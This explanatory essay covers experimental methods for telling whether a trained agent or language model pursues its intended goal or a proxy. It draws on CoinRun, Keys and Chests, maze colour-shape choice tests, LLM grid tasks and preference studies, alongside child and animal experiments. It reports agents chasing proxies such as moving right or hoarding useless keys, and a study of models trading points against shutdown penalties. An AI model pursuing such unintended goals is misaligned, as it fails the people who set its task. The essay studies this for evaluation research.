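Moving the coin does not show what the agent is following instead of the coin. Because the levels end in a tall wall, the goals "move right" and "move to the wall" would produce the same behavior whether or not the coin has moved.

Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. The agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so the true rate of exceptions is very probably below 3%. This clearly rejects "move to the wall", but not the wall-dependent coin seeker, which would have no reason to stop at a wall with no coin beside it.

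Training also produces a *critic*, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. The training algorithm uses these estimates to improve the policy, but the finished policy doesn't use them to choose actions. Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no significant difference at any stage.

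So the critic's value estimate doesn't depend on the coin either, but it favors a different target from the one the policy pursues. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked about 35 steps into the episode, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An agent that followed the critic would have stayed there, but the policy had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues infer that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct one.

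The critic and the policy share the same image-processing layers, so the critic's output isn't a direct measure of what the agent values, or clear evidence for the goal hypothesis. If those layers failed to detect a coin in the open, the critic's output wouldn't respond to the coin, and the policy would run past it for the same reason. The 950 images are consistent with an agent that detects the coin but doesn't value it, and also with an agent that doesn't properly detect it.

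### Equal-difficulty changes for a language model

Putting a coin in a random place changes both its location and how hard it is to reach. Arghal and colleagues avoided this in a 2026 experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for the walls, its own position and the goal. The researchers told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one step at a time.

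They generated 300 grids, in five sizes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and with six densities of walls. Then they changed each grid in four ways:

- They reflected it.
- They rotated it by 90 degrees.
- They transposed it, so that rows became columns.
- They swapped the starting point with the goal.

All four changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest path length, so the new grid is as hard as the old one. Swapping the start and the goal closely resembles starting a rat from the opposite arm of a maze.

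The model attempted each grid ten times. Arghal and colleagues stopped an attempt once it had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest path. They compared each grid with its changed version using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether gains and losses balance. None of the changes made a significant difference. For the success rate and the share of optimal steps, the p-values ran from 0.179 to 0.949, above the customary threshold of 0.05. The largest effect size was 0.109, where 0 means no effect.

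An agent that moved at random would also perform the same on a grid and its reflection, so this null result counts in the model's favor only because the model was also good at the task. On grids without inner walls, 100% of its steps were optimal, whereas random steps would be optimal between 25% and 50% of the time. Together, the two findings suggest that the model's moves depended on where the goal was.

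The test could also miss a bias it was meant to detect. An agent that prefers going right, for example, would do well when the goal is on the right and badly when it is on the left. Reflecting a grid turns one case into the other, so the agent would gain on some grids and lose on others. If the 300 original grids had goals on the left as often as on the right, the gains and losses would cancel, and the Wilcoxon test would not detect the preference, however strong it was. Sorting the grids by where the goal lies and comparing the groups would be more informative, as would checking whether the differences within pairs are larger than the differences between repeated attempts at the same grid.

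The CoinRun agent had found its coin in the same place in every training level, so moving the coin broke a link between coin and location that the agent could have relied on. Nobody has shown that GPT-OSS-20B learned from its training data to expect the goal in any particular part of a text grid, so passing the test is weak evidence that it would follow the goal rather than a proxy that had matched the goal in training.

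The null result is more useful for explaining the model's failures. The model's share of optimal steps fell as the grids got larger and the walls denser, down to 66.6% in the most maze-like grids. Its errors depended on difficulty rather than on where the goal was, as the skill hypothesis predicts. If the model had been heading for a favorite corner, the goal's position should have affected its errors. This evidence comes from one model, set to reason only briefly.

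### Placements and scenes that mislead

Some placements make every hypothesis predict the same result. If the coin lies in a sealed pocket, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that just goes right will both miss it. Langosco and colleagues therefore used only accessible locations. Otherwise, a coin seeker's score would fall, and its misses could be mistaken for evidence of a wrong goal. A baseline that makes the coin invisible on the same levels reveals part of the problem, since the agent wouldn't collect a coin in a sealed pocket there either.

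A coin can also be reachable in principle but beyond this agent's skills. In training, the coin was always to the right of the starting point, so the agent had little reason to practice going left, which it must do to get a coin it has run past. Armstrong and colleagues' agent, which jumped against the wall with the coin behind it, might never have learned to turn around, even though it looks like a very clear case of an agent that doesn't want the coin. An experimenter can limit this problem by separately scoring the coins that lie ahead of the agent and require only moves it already makes in training levels.

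The opposite mistake is to put the coins where the agent can hardly avoid them. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. This keeps coins from being out of reach in mid-air, but it probably puts many of them on surfaces the agent runs along anyway. The invisible-coin comparison corrects for coins the agent collects by accident, but it requires more episodes.

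Hiding the target also tests the agent's ability to search. Arghal and colleagues tried a version of their grid in which fog covered every cell the agent hadn't seen. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, and both it and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a far stronger model though no longer among the best, backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. Arghal and colleagues left this version out of their main experiments because they couldn't easily tell limited ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

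The hardest fault to rule out is that the change damages the agent's perception. When Shah and colleagues turned the view of their sphere-visiting agent upside down, the view no longer matched the controls and the agent got stuck, although nobody would say its goal had changed. Arghal and colleagues' change was much milder because they reflected the whole grid, so the picture, the walls and the correct moves still fitted together. Placing a coin in the open falls somewhere between the two, because the controls still work but the agent has never seen a coin without a wall next to it.

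Moving the coin in small steps can reduce the damage. Shah and colleagues' test levels allow this because they can confine the coins to the last tenth or fifth of a level. If the coin sits just short of its usual place, but high enough that the agent won't hit it by accident, the scene has hardly changed. An agent that has only learned to go right should pass underneath it. An agent whose goal is the coin but whose perception is fragile should still jump for it, and should begin to miss coins only as they get further from the wall.

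## Offering a choice between targets

When an agent ignores a moved target, it may not have been pursuing the target, or it may have been unable to reach it. A choice task reduces this ambiguity by placing two reachable objects in the same environment, each sharing a different feature with the training target, and recording which one the agent reaches first. For example, an agent trained to fetch a yellow line might have to choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

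Fetching either object takes the same ability to navigate the maze, so an agent that navigates badly should do badly with both. If the agent reliably fetches the gem, poor navigation probably isn't why it didn't fetch the line. But the agent might not have seen the line, and the choice task alone can't rule that out.

### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues ran this test in 2022. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in each maze, so location couldn't serve as a proxy. Then they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also in random places. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, the agent usually went for the gem (89% of 102 cases). With that many cases, the true rate is probably between 82% and 94%.

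Training rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, which didn't separate the color from the shape. Fetching the gem is therefore goal misgeneralization only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines.

The 89% leaves out mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This makes sense because even an agent that wanted the gem would have touched the line first. Langosco and colleagues don't mention leaving out the opposite cases, where the gem blocked the way to the line. Those mazes would count toward the gem whichever target the agent wanted.

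Random placement also balances position and distance only on average. An agent that always takes the nearer object would fetch the gem about half the time and appear to have no preference. A better method is to run each maze twice, swapping the two objects for the second run as Woodward swapped the toys, and see whether the agent goes to the gem both times.

### A line that the agent often couldn't see

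Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more serious problem in the images the agent received. The program shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, which leaves each square of the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line invisible in about half and the gem invisible in about 20%.

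A line the agent can't see isn't in its *feasible set*, the options it can notice and carry out. If the agent had no preference, took whichever object it could see, and otherwise reached one at random, it would still fetch the gem about 65% of the time, because the gem is visible more often. Visibility therefore accounts for some of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, pure colors and objects that stayed visible after shrinking. The mazes had no dead ends, so neither object could block the only route to the other. A training run took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on over ten million episodes. They measured skill separately, by episode length. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for a random one.

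To measure how often agents reach an object by accident, they also made one of the objects invisible. An agent on its way to the other object stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time, so they counted fetching an object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it. But this score does not distinguish an agent that sees the line and doesn't want it from one that can't see the line, because both will fetch the gem first 80% of the time. A score well above 80% would suggest that the agent is steering around the other object. Some agents trained on a red line did this with blue and green lines, perhaps because they mistook the lines for walls.

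### The same training with a different random seed

The first 100 agents in the simpler maze differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and, here, its training mazes. Most navigated well and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several navigated equally well and had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

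Ramanauskas and Şimşek think each agent learned to find the target through one color channel. The network receives each image as three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line through either, and training doesn't favor one over the other. On a black background, an agent that uses only the red channel can't see a green line, so it fetches the gem. An agent that uses the green channel can see both objects, and the two researchers think these are the agents that chose the green line.

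If they are right, the gem-fetching agents in that test showed no preference for yellow over lines, because they could see only the gem. The agents that could see both objects chose by shape.

To check the idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave 100 agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. This supports the idea fairly well, but another factor was also involved. Agents trained on a *red* line against black could have found it only through the red grid, yet they too split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek couldn't explain this.

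Changing the random seed also produced rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Developers who train and test a single agent can't tell whether it is typical.

### Cue conflict in image recognition

Image recognition research uses a similar test and has had similar problems with it. In a 2019 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People usually named the object with that shape, while image-recognition networks more often named the one with that texture. Many researchers concluded from this *cue-conflict* test that such networks rely on texture.

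Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a network may follow one cue over another because it is more conspicuous. In the blended images, the texture also covered the background, so more of it was visible. They instead removed one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they suppressed texture, but only 28% when they scrambled the small-scale shapes. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that a network's internal layers may still encode the cue it doesn't follow. If the same holds for an agent in a maze, it might encode the red line and still go to the gem.

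The usual score in these tests also ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one that names them 80% and 20% of the time. When networks could give any answer, they named the shape in 4% of the original blended images and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither.

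Choice tasks for agents need the same precaution. An agent that reaches the gem in 8 episodes, the line in 2 and neither in 90 doesn't have an 80% preference for gems in any useful sense. In those 90 episodes, it may have had neither object as its goal, failed to detect them or got stuck. Testing it with its original target in the same mazes would help to show which.

### Turning choices into scores

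*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Young, tested far more pairs of objects. The agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach a goal object with a particular color and shape. Training used three colors and four shapes, which gave twelve possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on eight goals in a second stage, one goal per copy. This made 108 agents for the main analysis.

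The tests added a color and two shapes that no agent had encountered in training, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. An episode ended when the agent reached either object or had taken 200 steps.

They then asked whether an agent's choices were consistent enough for each object to have a single score. If s_A and s_B are the scores of objects A and B, the model gives the probability of choosing A as

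P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The model is strict because two comparisons determine a third. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an agent chooses a red cross over a red ring in 80% of episodes, and the red ring over a blue ring in 75%. These are odds of 4 to 1 and 3 to 1, which correspond to score differences of ln 4 (1.39) and ln 3 (1.10). The red cross must then score 2.49 higher than the blue ring, which gives odds of 12 to 1, so the agent should choose the cross over the blue ring 92% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the scores give the right order but overstate the strength of the preference. If it does so 30% of the time, its preferences are circular and no set of scores can describe them.

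Brown and Young also give "neither" a score. If an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 30 and neither in 10, they count this as A beating B by 60 to 30, A beating "neither" by 60 to 10 and B beating "neither" by 30 to 10. They set the score of "neither" to zero, so a positive score means that the agent tends to reach the object.

To test the model, they calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This figure covers nearly all of the 298 agents in the wider study, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It leaves out pairs where the agent's choices were close to even. It also tests only the order of the scores, so the prediction for the agent that chose the cross 60% of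 the time instead of 92% would count as correct. Their other measures suggest that the predicted percentages were off by about nine points on average.

This result is notable because training never required these agents to rank unfamiliar objects. A poor fit would have been harder to interpret, since even an agent with consistent goals can fit the model poorly. Suppose an agent always prefers A to B and B to C, but steps on the wrong object by accident 20% of the time, as in the 5-by-5 mazes. It would reach the object it prefers 80% of the time in all three comparisons, while the formula predicts 94% for A over C.

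### Shape, color and earlier training

On average, the agents' preferences followed shape more than color. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses, for example, strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects. But some agents followed color more. One trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and cared little about diamonds.

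Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favored blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on red crosses did. When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier training also interfered with new preferences. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued the cross shape much less than if it had trained on red crosses from the start.

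Brown and Young explain both effects with a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its color and shape values. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, with most of the increase going to features the network learns easily. If red already has a high value, a red cross starts out close to that level and the cross shape gains little. The second stage doesn't lower the value of blue or diamonds, so those preferences remain. When fitted to all the agents, the model identified the preferred object in 79% of pairs where the agent's choices weren't close to evenly split. A version that used only the last stage of training did so in 72%.

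Brown and Young used only one random seed for each agent. Chance shouldn't affect averages over many agents much, but it could partly explain the contrast between the agents trained on red crosses and those trained on red diamonds.

### Whether a consistent ranking shows a goal

Consistent choices rule out an agent that behaves erratically around unfamiliar objects, but an agent that approaches whatever stands out most could also choose consistently. If some objects always stand out more than others, such an agent will produce a stable ranking. The score formula may fit that ranking very well, but the scores would measure how much each object stands out.

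Some of Brown and Young's results look like effects of visibility. Black objects are presumably hard to pick out in a maze with black walls, and agents trained on black goals relied on shape instead. But ordinary visibility can't explain why agents with different training rank the same objects differently, or why agents once trained on blue diamonds favor them more than other agents do. A defender of the skill hypothesis would have to say that training changes what the network can detect. That is plausible, given how the color channels worked, and it would also explain why first-stage preferences survive.

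The score of the losing object helps show whether the agent's choice reflects a preference. If the agent prefers A to B but B has a clearly positive score, the agent can evidently find B and go to it, so its choice of A looks more like a preference. If B's score is negative, the agent may dislike B or may hardly notice it. On average, the agents' scores for objects were negative, so this question remains open for many of the pairs.

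A more direct test is to change the background so that the preferred object is faint, but the agent can still find it when it is the only object in the maze. An agent whose goal is to reach crosses should still choose the faint cross over a bright ring, while an agent that approaches whatever stands out should switch to the ring.

### Choices for language models

A language model can be offered a choice between two tasks described in a prompt. It can read both, but their order can affect its choice as much as visibility does in a maze. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to start on the one they chose. They randomized the order and added a position term to the score formula. In a test with pairs of questions, six of the models were so biased by position that they would have picked the option in the favored position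 at least 76% of the time if both were equally attractive. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a similar test that presents every pair in both orders and includes an option to decline, with a score fixed at zero.

Wang and colleagues also found that most models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words, than of a creative one, which they call an aversion to tedium. Limited skill could also explain this, since a model that wants to sort correctly has a reason to choose 40 words over 80 if it expects to make mistakes on a long list. But the effect was stronger in more capable models, which should have less trouble with long lists.

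Attaching a penalty to an option can show how strongly a model prefers it, provided that the model understands the penalty. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told eight models to maximize their points by choosing 1, 2 or 3. In most versions, choosing 3 earned the most points but carried a penalty, such as being shut down, with a severity from 0 to 10. Severity 0 is a control, because a model that still avoids 3 is reacting to the wording and not to the penalty. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed none.

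Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, used a longer task with four virtual rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to read and answer. One room's letters were about subjects the model had said it liked. The other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model. They shuffled the rooms for each session and began with a tour to show the model its options. After the model had read four letters, entering a room either cost or earned coins from then on, depending on the session. In some sessions, the favorite room cost 20 coins and the criticism room cost 2, out of a budget of 200. In others, entering the favorite room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20. They ran ten sessions of each kind with each of three Claude models from 2025.

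| Model | Letters read in favorite room, no coins | With prices | With payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favored the room that matched their stated interests, and Sonnet 3.7 didn't. The other columns are harder to interpret. A model choosing among four rooms at random would score 25%. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a share of around 25% still shows a strong preference when the favorite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest. The price matters only if coins are scarce or valuable, though, and the researchers never told the models what the coins were for. In 26 of the 28 sessions with prices and a recorded final balance, the model finished with more than 120 coins unspent.

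Some of the drop is probably due to a lack of skill. Sonnet 4 didn't understand that it could stay in a room and keep reading after paying once, and it often got stuck repeating the same actions. Opus 4 sometimes behaved as though it had run out of coins when it had plenty. Sessions in which every room cost the same would have been a good control. If Sonnet 4 had dropped to 28% there too, the likely cause would be confusion about the coins rather than the price of its favorite room.

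## Adding and removing obstacles and costs

A choice between two objects shows which one an agent prefers, but not how much trouble the agent would accept to get it. An experimenter can test this by changing what lies between the agent and its target. An agent that wants the target should find another route when its usual one is blocked, skip a step that has become useless, and give up only when reaching the target is more trouble than it is worth to the agent. An agent that wants the target but lacks skill should keep trying, and fail more often as the obstacles get harder.

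Going around an added obstacle is good evidence that the agent is trying to reach something beyond it, because an agent that had memorized a series of moves would get stuck. But it doesn't show what the agent is trying to reach. In CoinRun, an agent that is only trying to move right also gets past walls. To distinguish that goal from reaching the coin, the test needs a detour that suits only one of them, such as one that leads back to the left before it reaches the coin.

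### A refused climb and a second one

Psychologists who study how people interpret actions often assume that an agent weighs rewards against costs. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, write this as

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

R(S) is the reward of reaching situation S, C(A) is the cost of the action A that leads there, and U is the utility, which the agent tries to maximize. The cost depends on the agent as well as the obstacle, since a wall is harder for a bad climber to get over.

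Suppose an agent refuses to climb a wall to reach a coin. (The numbers are made up.) It may value the coin at 2 and be a good climber, so that climbing subtracts 4. Or it may value the coin at 10 and be a bad climber, so that climbing subtracts 12. The utility U of climbing for the coin is −2 in both cases. If the agent climbs with probability 1 / (1 + e^−U), which allows for some mistakes, it refuses 88% of the time under either explanation, so the refusal isn't evidence for one over the other.

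The experimenter then puts a gem behind the same wall, knowing from tests on level ground that the agent values the gem at 8. A good climber gets a utility of 4 from climbing and does so 98% of the time, while a bad climber gets −4 and climbs 2% of the time. Suppose that before this test, the agent was equally likely to have refused the first time because it cared little for the coin or because it climbs badly. If it climbs for the gem, the odds are about 55 to 1 that it cared little for the coin. If it refuses again, the odds are about 55 to 1 that it climbs badly.

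The experimenter would usually learn less from removing the wall, because even an agent that hardly cares about a target is likely to fetch it when it is easy to reach. Without the wall, the agent would fetch the coin 88% of the time if it valued the coin at 2 and almost always if it valued the coin at 10, so fetching it would favor the stronger desire by only 1.14 to 1.

### How children and infants reason about costs

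Someone who watches an agent act can reason backward from the action to the reward and the cost. Liu and colleagues use Bayes' rule for this:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | C, R) · P(R, C)

In words, a combination of reward and cost becomes more believable the better it predicts the action and the more plausible it was beforehand.

*I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2014) tested whether five- and six-year-olds can reason like this. The children learned that the puppet Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, while Grover liked both equally. When both treats were on a short box, each puppet took the cookie. When the cookie was on a tall box, each took the cracker from the short one. The experimenter said that one puppet couldn't climb the tall box and asked which. Twelve of 16 children picked Cookie Monster, who had a reason to climb but didn't.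 In a version with other treats, where only Grover had a preference, 13 of 16 picked Grover.

Children could also design the test. In another experiment, they had to place a favorite treat and a less popular one on the two boxes to find out whether a puppet could climb. Fourteen of 16 put the favorite on the tall box. This is the right answer, because a puppet whose favorite treat is on the short box will take it however well he climbs. With the favorite on the tall box, he should climb only if

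R(favorite) − R(other) > C(tall box) − C(short box)

and the right-hand side depends on his skill. The children might simply have been used to adults putting treats out of reach. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the treats were already in place and the children decided which puppet to send in. Twelve of 16 sent the one whose favorite was on the tall box.

Likewise, to learn whether a trained agent can get over an obstacle, the experimenter should put something behind it that the agent is known to want. But the children's task was easier than that of most experimenters, because the children knew what the puppets liked and had to infer only what the puppets could do. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues didn't test whether children can infer both at once.

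Liu and colleagues showed 80 ten-month-olds animations in which an agent could approach either of two targets. The agent jumped a low barrier to reach the first target but refused a medium one. For the second target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a tall one. Then both targets appeared with nothing in the way. Across three experiments, infants looked longer when the agent chose the first target (26.99 seconds on average) than when it chose the second (21.64 seconds), which suggests they expected it to choose the second. Two of the experiments used ramps and gaps instead of barriers, so the infants were probably not responding only to the height of the jump.

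This design is useful however the infants interpreted it. The agent jumped the medium barrier for one target, so its refusal to jump the same barrier for the other can't be due to a lack of ability. The agent's choices also put limits on each target's value. An earlier version of the study, *What's worth the effort* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), gives the barrier heights as 1, 6 and 10 units and notes that the effort an agent makes to reach a goal is a lower limit on the goal's value. A refusal gives an upper limit, so the target for which the agent refused the medium barrier is worth between a 1-unit and a 6-unit jump, and the other is worth between a 6-unit and a 10-unit jump.

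### Success against difficulty, persistence against price

With a trained agent, an experimenter can test more than a few barriers and plot two curves. One shows how often the agent succeeds as the task gets harder, so that each attempt is more likely to fail. The other shows how long the agent keeps trying as each attempt uses up more of some resource, such as steps or points.

| What the experimenter raises | Agent wants the target but lacks skill | Agent has the skill but wants the target only a little | Agent has the skill but wants something else |
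|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, at a low fixed price | Keeps trying, succeeds less and less often | Keeps trying, usually succeeds | Doesn't try |
| Price, at a fixed difficulty | Keeps paying and failing | Stops once the price exceeds the value | Doesn't pay |

The decline that Arghal and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-20B on larger text grids is a difficulty curve of this kind. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 by 7 grids to 95.2%, 84.1%, 79.4% and finally 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. This fits a lack of skill, but a model that used less of its skill on long tasks could produce the same curve.

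A success rate combines two things, the share of episodes in which the agent tries and the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always tries and succeeds 40% of the time scores the same as one that tries 40% of the time and always succeeds. The experimenter should therefore count attempts separately. (Everitt and colleagues' measure of effort instead adjusts for what the agent is able to do.)

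The persistence curve is harder to interpret, because an agent that expects to fail has less reason to try. If an agent values the target at R and succeeds with probability p, an attempt is worth making only when p × R is greater than the cost. An agent that values the target at 10 and succeeds 30% of the time should stop trying when the cost reaches 3. So should an agent that values the target at 3 and always succeeds. Their persistence curves are identical, although the first agent is less skilled and the second wants the target less. The success rate of their attempts distinguishes them.

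Animal researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. In a *progressive-ratio* test, an animal has to respond more times for each new reward. The mice in *Activation of Ventral Tegmental Area 5-HT2C Receptors Reduces Incentive Motivation* had to respond once for the first reward, nine times for the fifth and 32 times for the tenth. Many researchers measure motivation by the *breakpoint*, the point at which the animal stops. *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule* warns that the breakpoint also shifts when the experimenter changes the type of response or the size of the steps, neither of which should affect how much the animal wants the food. The mouse study therefore fitted a model to the whole session, with one number for the shortest time a response takes and another for how long one reward keeps the animal active.

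Another remedy is to vary both the reward and the work required to earn it. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* describes rats that work for electrical stimulation of the brain, and calls the results of single-curve methods "fundamentally ambiguous". If a drug makes a rat work less, the rat may need stronger stimulation than before, or it may be willing to do less work for each reward. *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act* shows two such changes that produce virtually identical curves but are easy to tell apart on a three-dimensional plot of effort against stimulation strength and required work.

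A few well-chosen conditions can also rule out the simplest explanations. In a maze test that *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* credits to Salamone and colleagues, one arm holds four food pellets behind a barrier and the other holds two pellets with no barrier. Normal rats prefer to climb for the four pellets, but rats with depleted dopamine, a signaling chemical in the brain, switch to the two. As *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* describes, the depleted rats still choose the larger meal when there is no barrier, and they mostly still climb when the other arm is empty. These results rule out the explanations that the rats no longer prefer the larger meal or can't climb.

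The usual interpretation is that dopamine affects the willingness to make an effort rather than the value of food. The three conditions don't quite establish this. Suppose that four pellets are worth 10 to a normal rat, two are worth 5 and the climb costs 4. Raising the cost of the climb to 6 would produce all three results, and so would halving the value of all food.

### Reversing the scarcity of keys

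Making obstacles easier to overcome can also reveal a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues did this in 2022 with Keys and Chests, a maze game based on an idea Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent picks up a key by touching it, and can then open a chest by touching that. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward.

The agent was trained with twice as many chests as keys and tested with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys in the test were useless. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the icons in the corner of the screen that show which keys it holds. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

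The agent could open chests, but it may not have known when to stop collecting keys. Every key could open a chest in training, so an agent whose goal was to open chests would never have had to learn that a key can be surplus. Collecting surplus keys also lost the agent little reward, because training reduced the value of a later reward by only 0.1% per step. Taking 50 extra steps would have reduced the value of the last chest by about 5%.

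Chasing the icons looks like better evidence of a goal, since an agent seeking chests should not neglect one to chase keys it already has. However, this agent had no memory, and the icons were its only sign that it was holding keys. If it mistook the icons for keys in the maze, it may not have known that it could open the chest.

Another test could give the agent one key, with a chest nearby and a spare key far away. An agent that wants to open chests has no reason to walk past the nearby chest, even if it overrates spare keys. The experimenter should also run the level without the spare key. If the agent opens the chest in that version, it can evidently tell that it is holding a key.

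### A locked door, no door and two equal routes

In 2026, Arghal and colleagues tried a similar change on GPT-OSS-20B, with about 100 runs of each kind. In the first grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key. The second grid had the key but no door. The third had two equally short routes to the goal with a key on one of them, and they also ran it without the key for comparison.

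| | Locked door | No door | Two routes, key on one | Two routes, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs in which the model picked up the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

The model did very well with the locked door, so it could plan a detour when it needed one. It mostly stopped taking the detour once the door was gone, whereas an agent that always fetched the key first would have kept taking it. But it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

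That 75% is less dramatic than it sounds, because only about 3% of moves were non-optimal. Some non-optimal moves would also head toward the key's square even if it were empty, and Arghal and colleagues didn't run the second grid without the key, so there is no baseline for how many.

The 67.3% figure has a similar weakness. A model with no preference between the routes should take each about half the time, and chance would rarely produce 67.3% in 100 runs. But the model may have favored that side of the grid even without the key. The runs without a key could settle this, if Arghal and colleagues reported how often the model took the same route in them. The drop in success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%, which they attribute to the key, could easily be chance.

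If the key did attract the model, there are at least three possible reasons. The model may have had a second goal of collecting keys. It may have had a habit of moving toward keys; Arghal and colleagues suggest something close to this when they point out that keys usually mean progress in games. Or it may have misread its prompt, which explained how keys and doors work and stressed that "you must pick up the key before you can open the door". If the model wrongly concluded from this that it needed the key, it was still pursuing the intended goal, and the failure was one of skill.

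The results don't fit well with a strong goal of collecting the key. The model usually skipped the key when getting it required a detour, and took it more often when it lay on an equally short route. An agent that valued keys very little would behave this way, although the two grids also differed in layout. Arghal and colleagues add that the key distracted the model even in runs where the model didn't collect it. An agent that wanted the key would be more likely to finish the detour. The model chose each move separately from a new picture of the grid, so a brief attraction to the key or an occasional misreading could easily send it one step off course.

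Changing the prompt would separate these explanations further. If the prompt said that there were no doors and that keys did nothing, a model that had misread its instructions should leave the key alone, but a model that valued keys should still collect them when doing so has no downside. If the prompt called the key a lamp but kept the rule that it opens doors, any habit learned from games should weaken, while the misreading should persist.

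## Showing that the agent could have done it

If GPT-OSS-20B misread its prompt about the keys, then it lacked knowledge, and the number of keys it picked up can't show that collecting them was its goal. Before concluding that an agent has the wrong goal, an experimenter should show that it could have produced the intended outcome under the test conditions. A *positive control* does this by showing that the agent has the relevant skill, so a lack of that skill can't explain its failure.

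### Perception, knowledge and execution

To reach a target, an agent has to perceive it, know how to get to it and carry out the moves. Most controls establish only one of these abilities. Suppose an agent runs past a coin on a ledge in the middle of a CoinRun level, or a language model does the same in a text version of the game.

| What the control establishes | Example | Skill explanation that survives |
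|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent moves differently when the coin is on the ledge than when the ledge is empty | It can't find a route to the ledge or can't make the jump |
| Knowledge | The language model, when asked, explains how to get the coin | It overlooks the coin while playing or bungles the moves |
| Execution | The experimenter makes the ledge part of the only route to the end of the level, and the agent crosses it | It doesn't recognize a coin on a ledge |
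| All three | The experimenter removes whatever else attracts the agent, and it fetches the coin from the same ledge | It can't cope with the coin and the other attraction at once |

Experimenters often point out that the agent still dodges obstacles, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun. Dodging a monster shows that the agent can detect monsters and time its jumps, but not that it can recognize a coin that has moved. Monsters appeared throughout the training levels, and an agent that didn't detect them died. The coin was always beside the end wall, so an agent that never learned to detect it lost no reward. Making the coin invisible can't distinguish such an agent from one that can detect the coin but doesn't have it as a goal.

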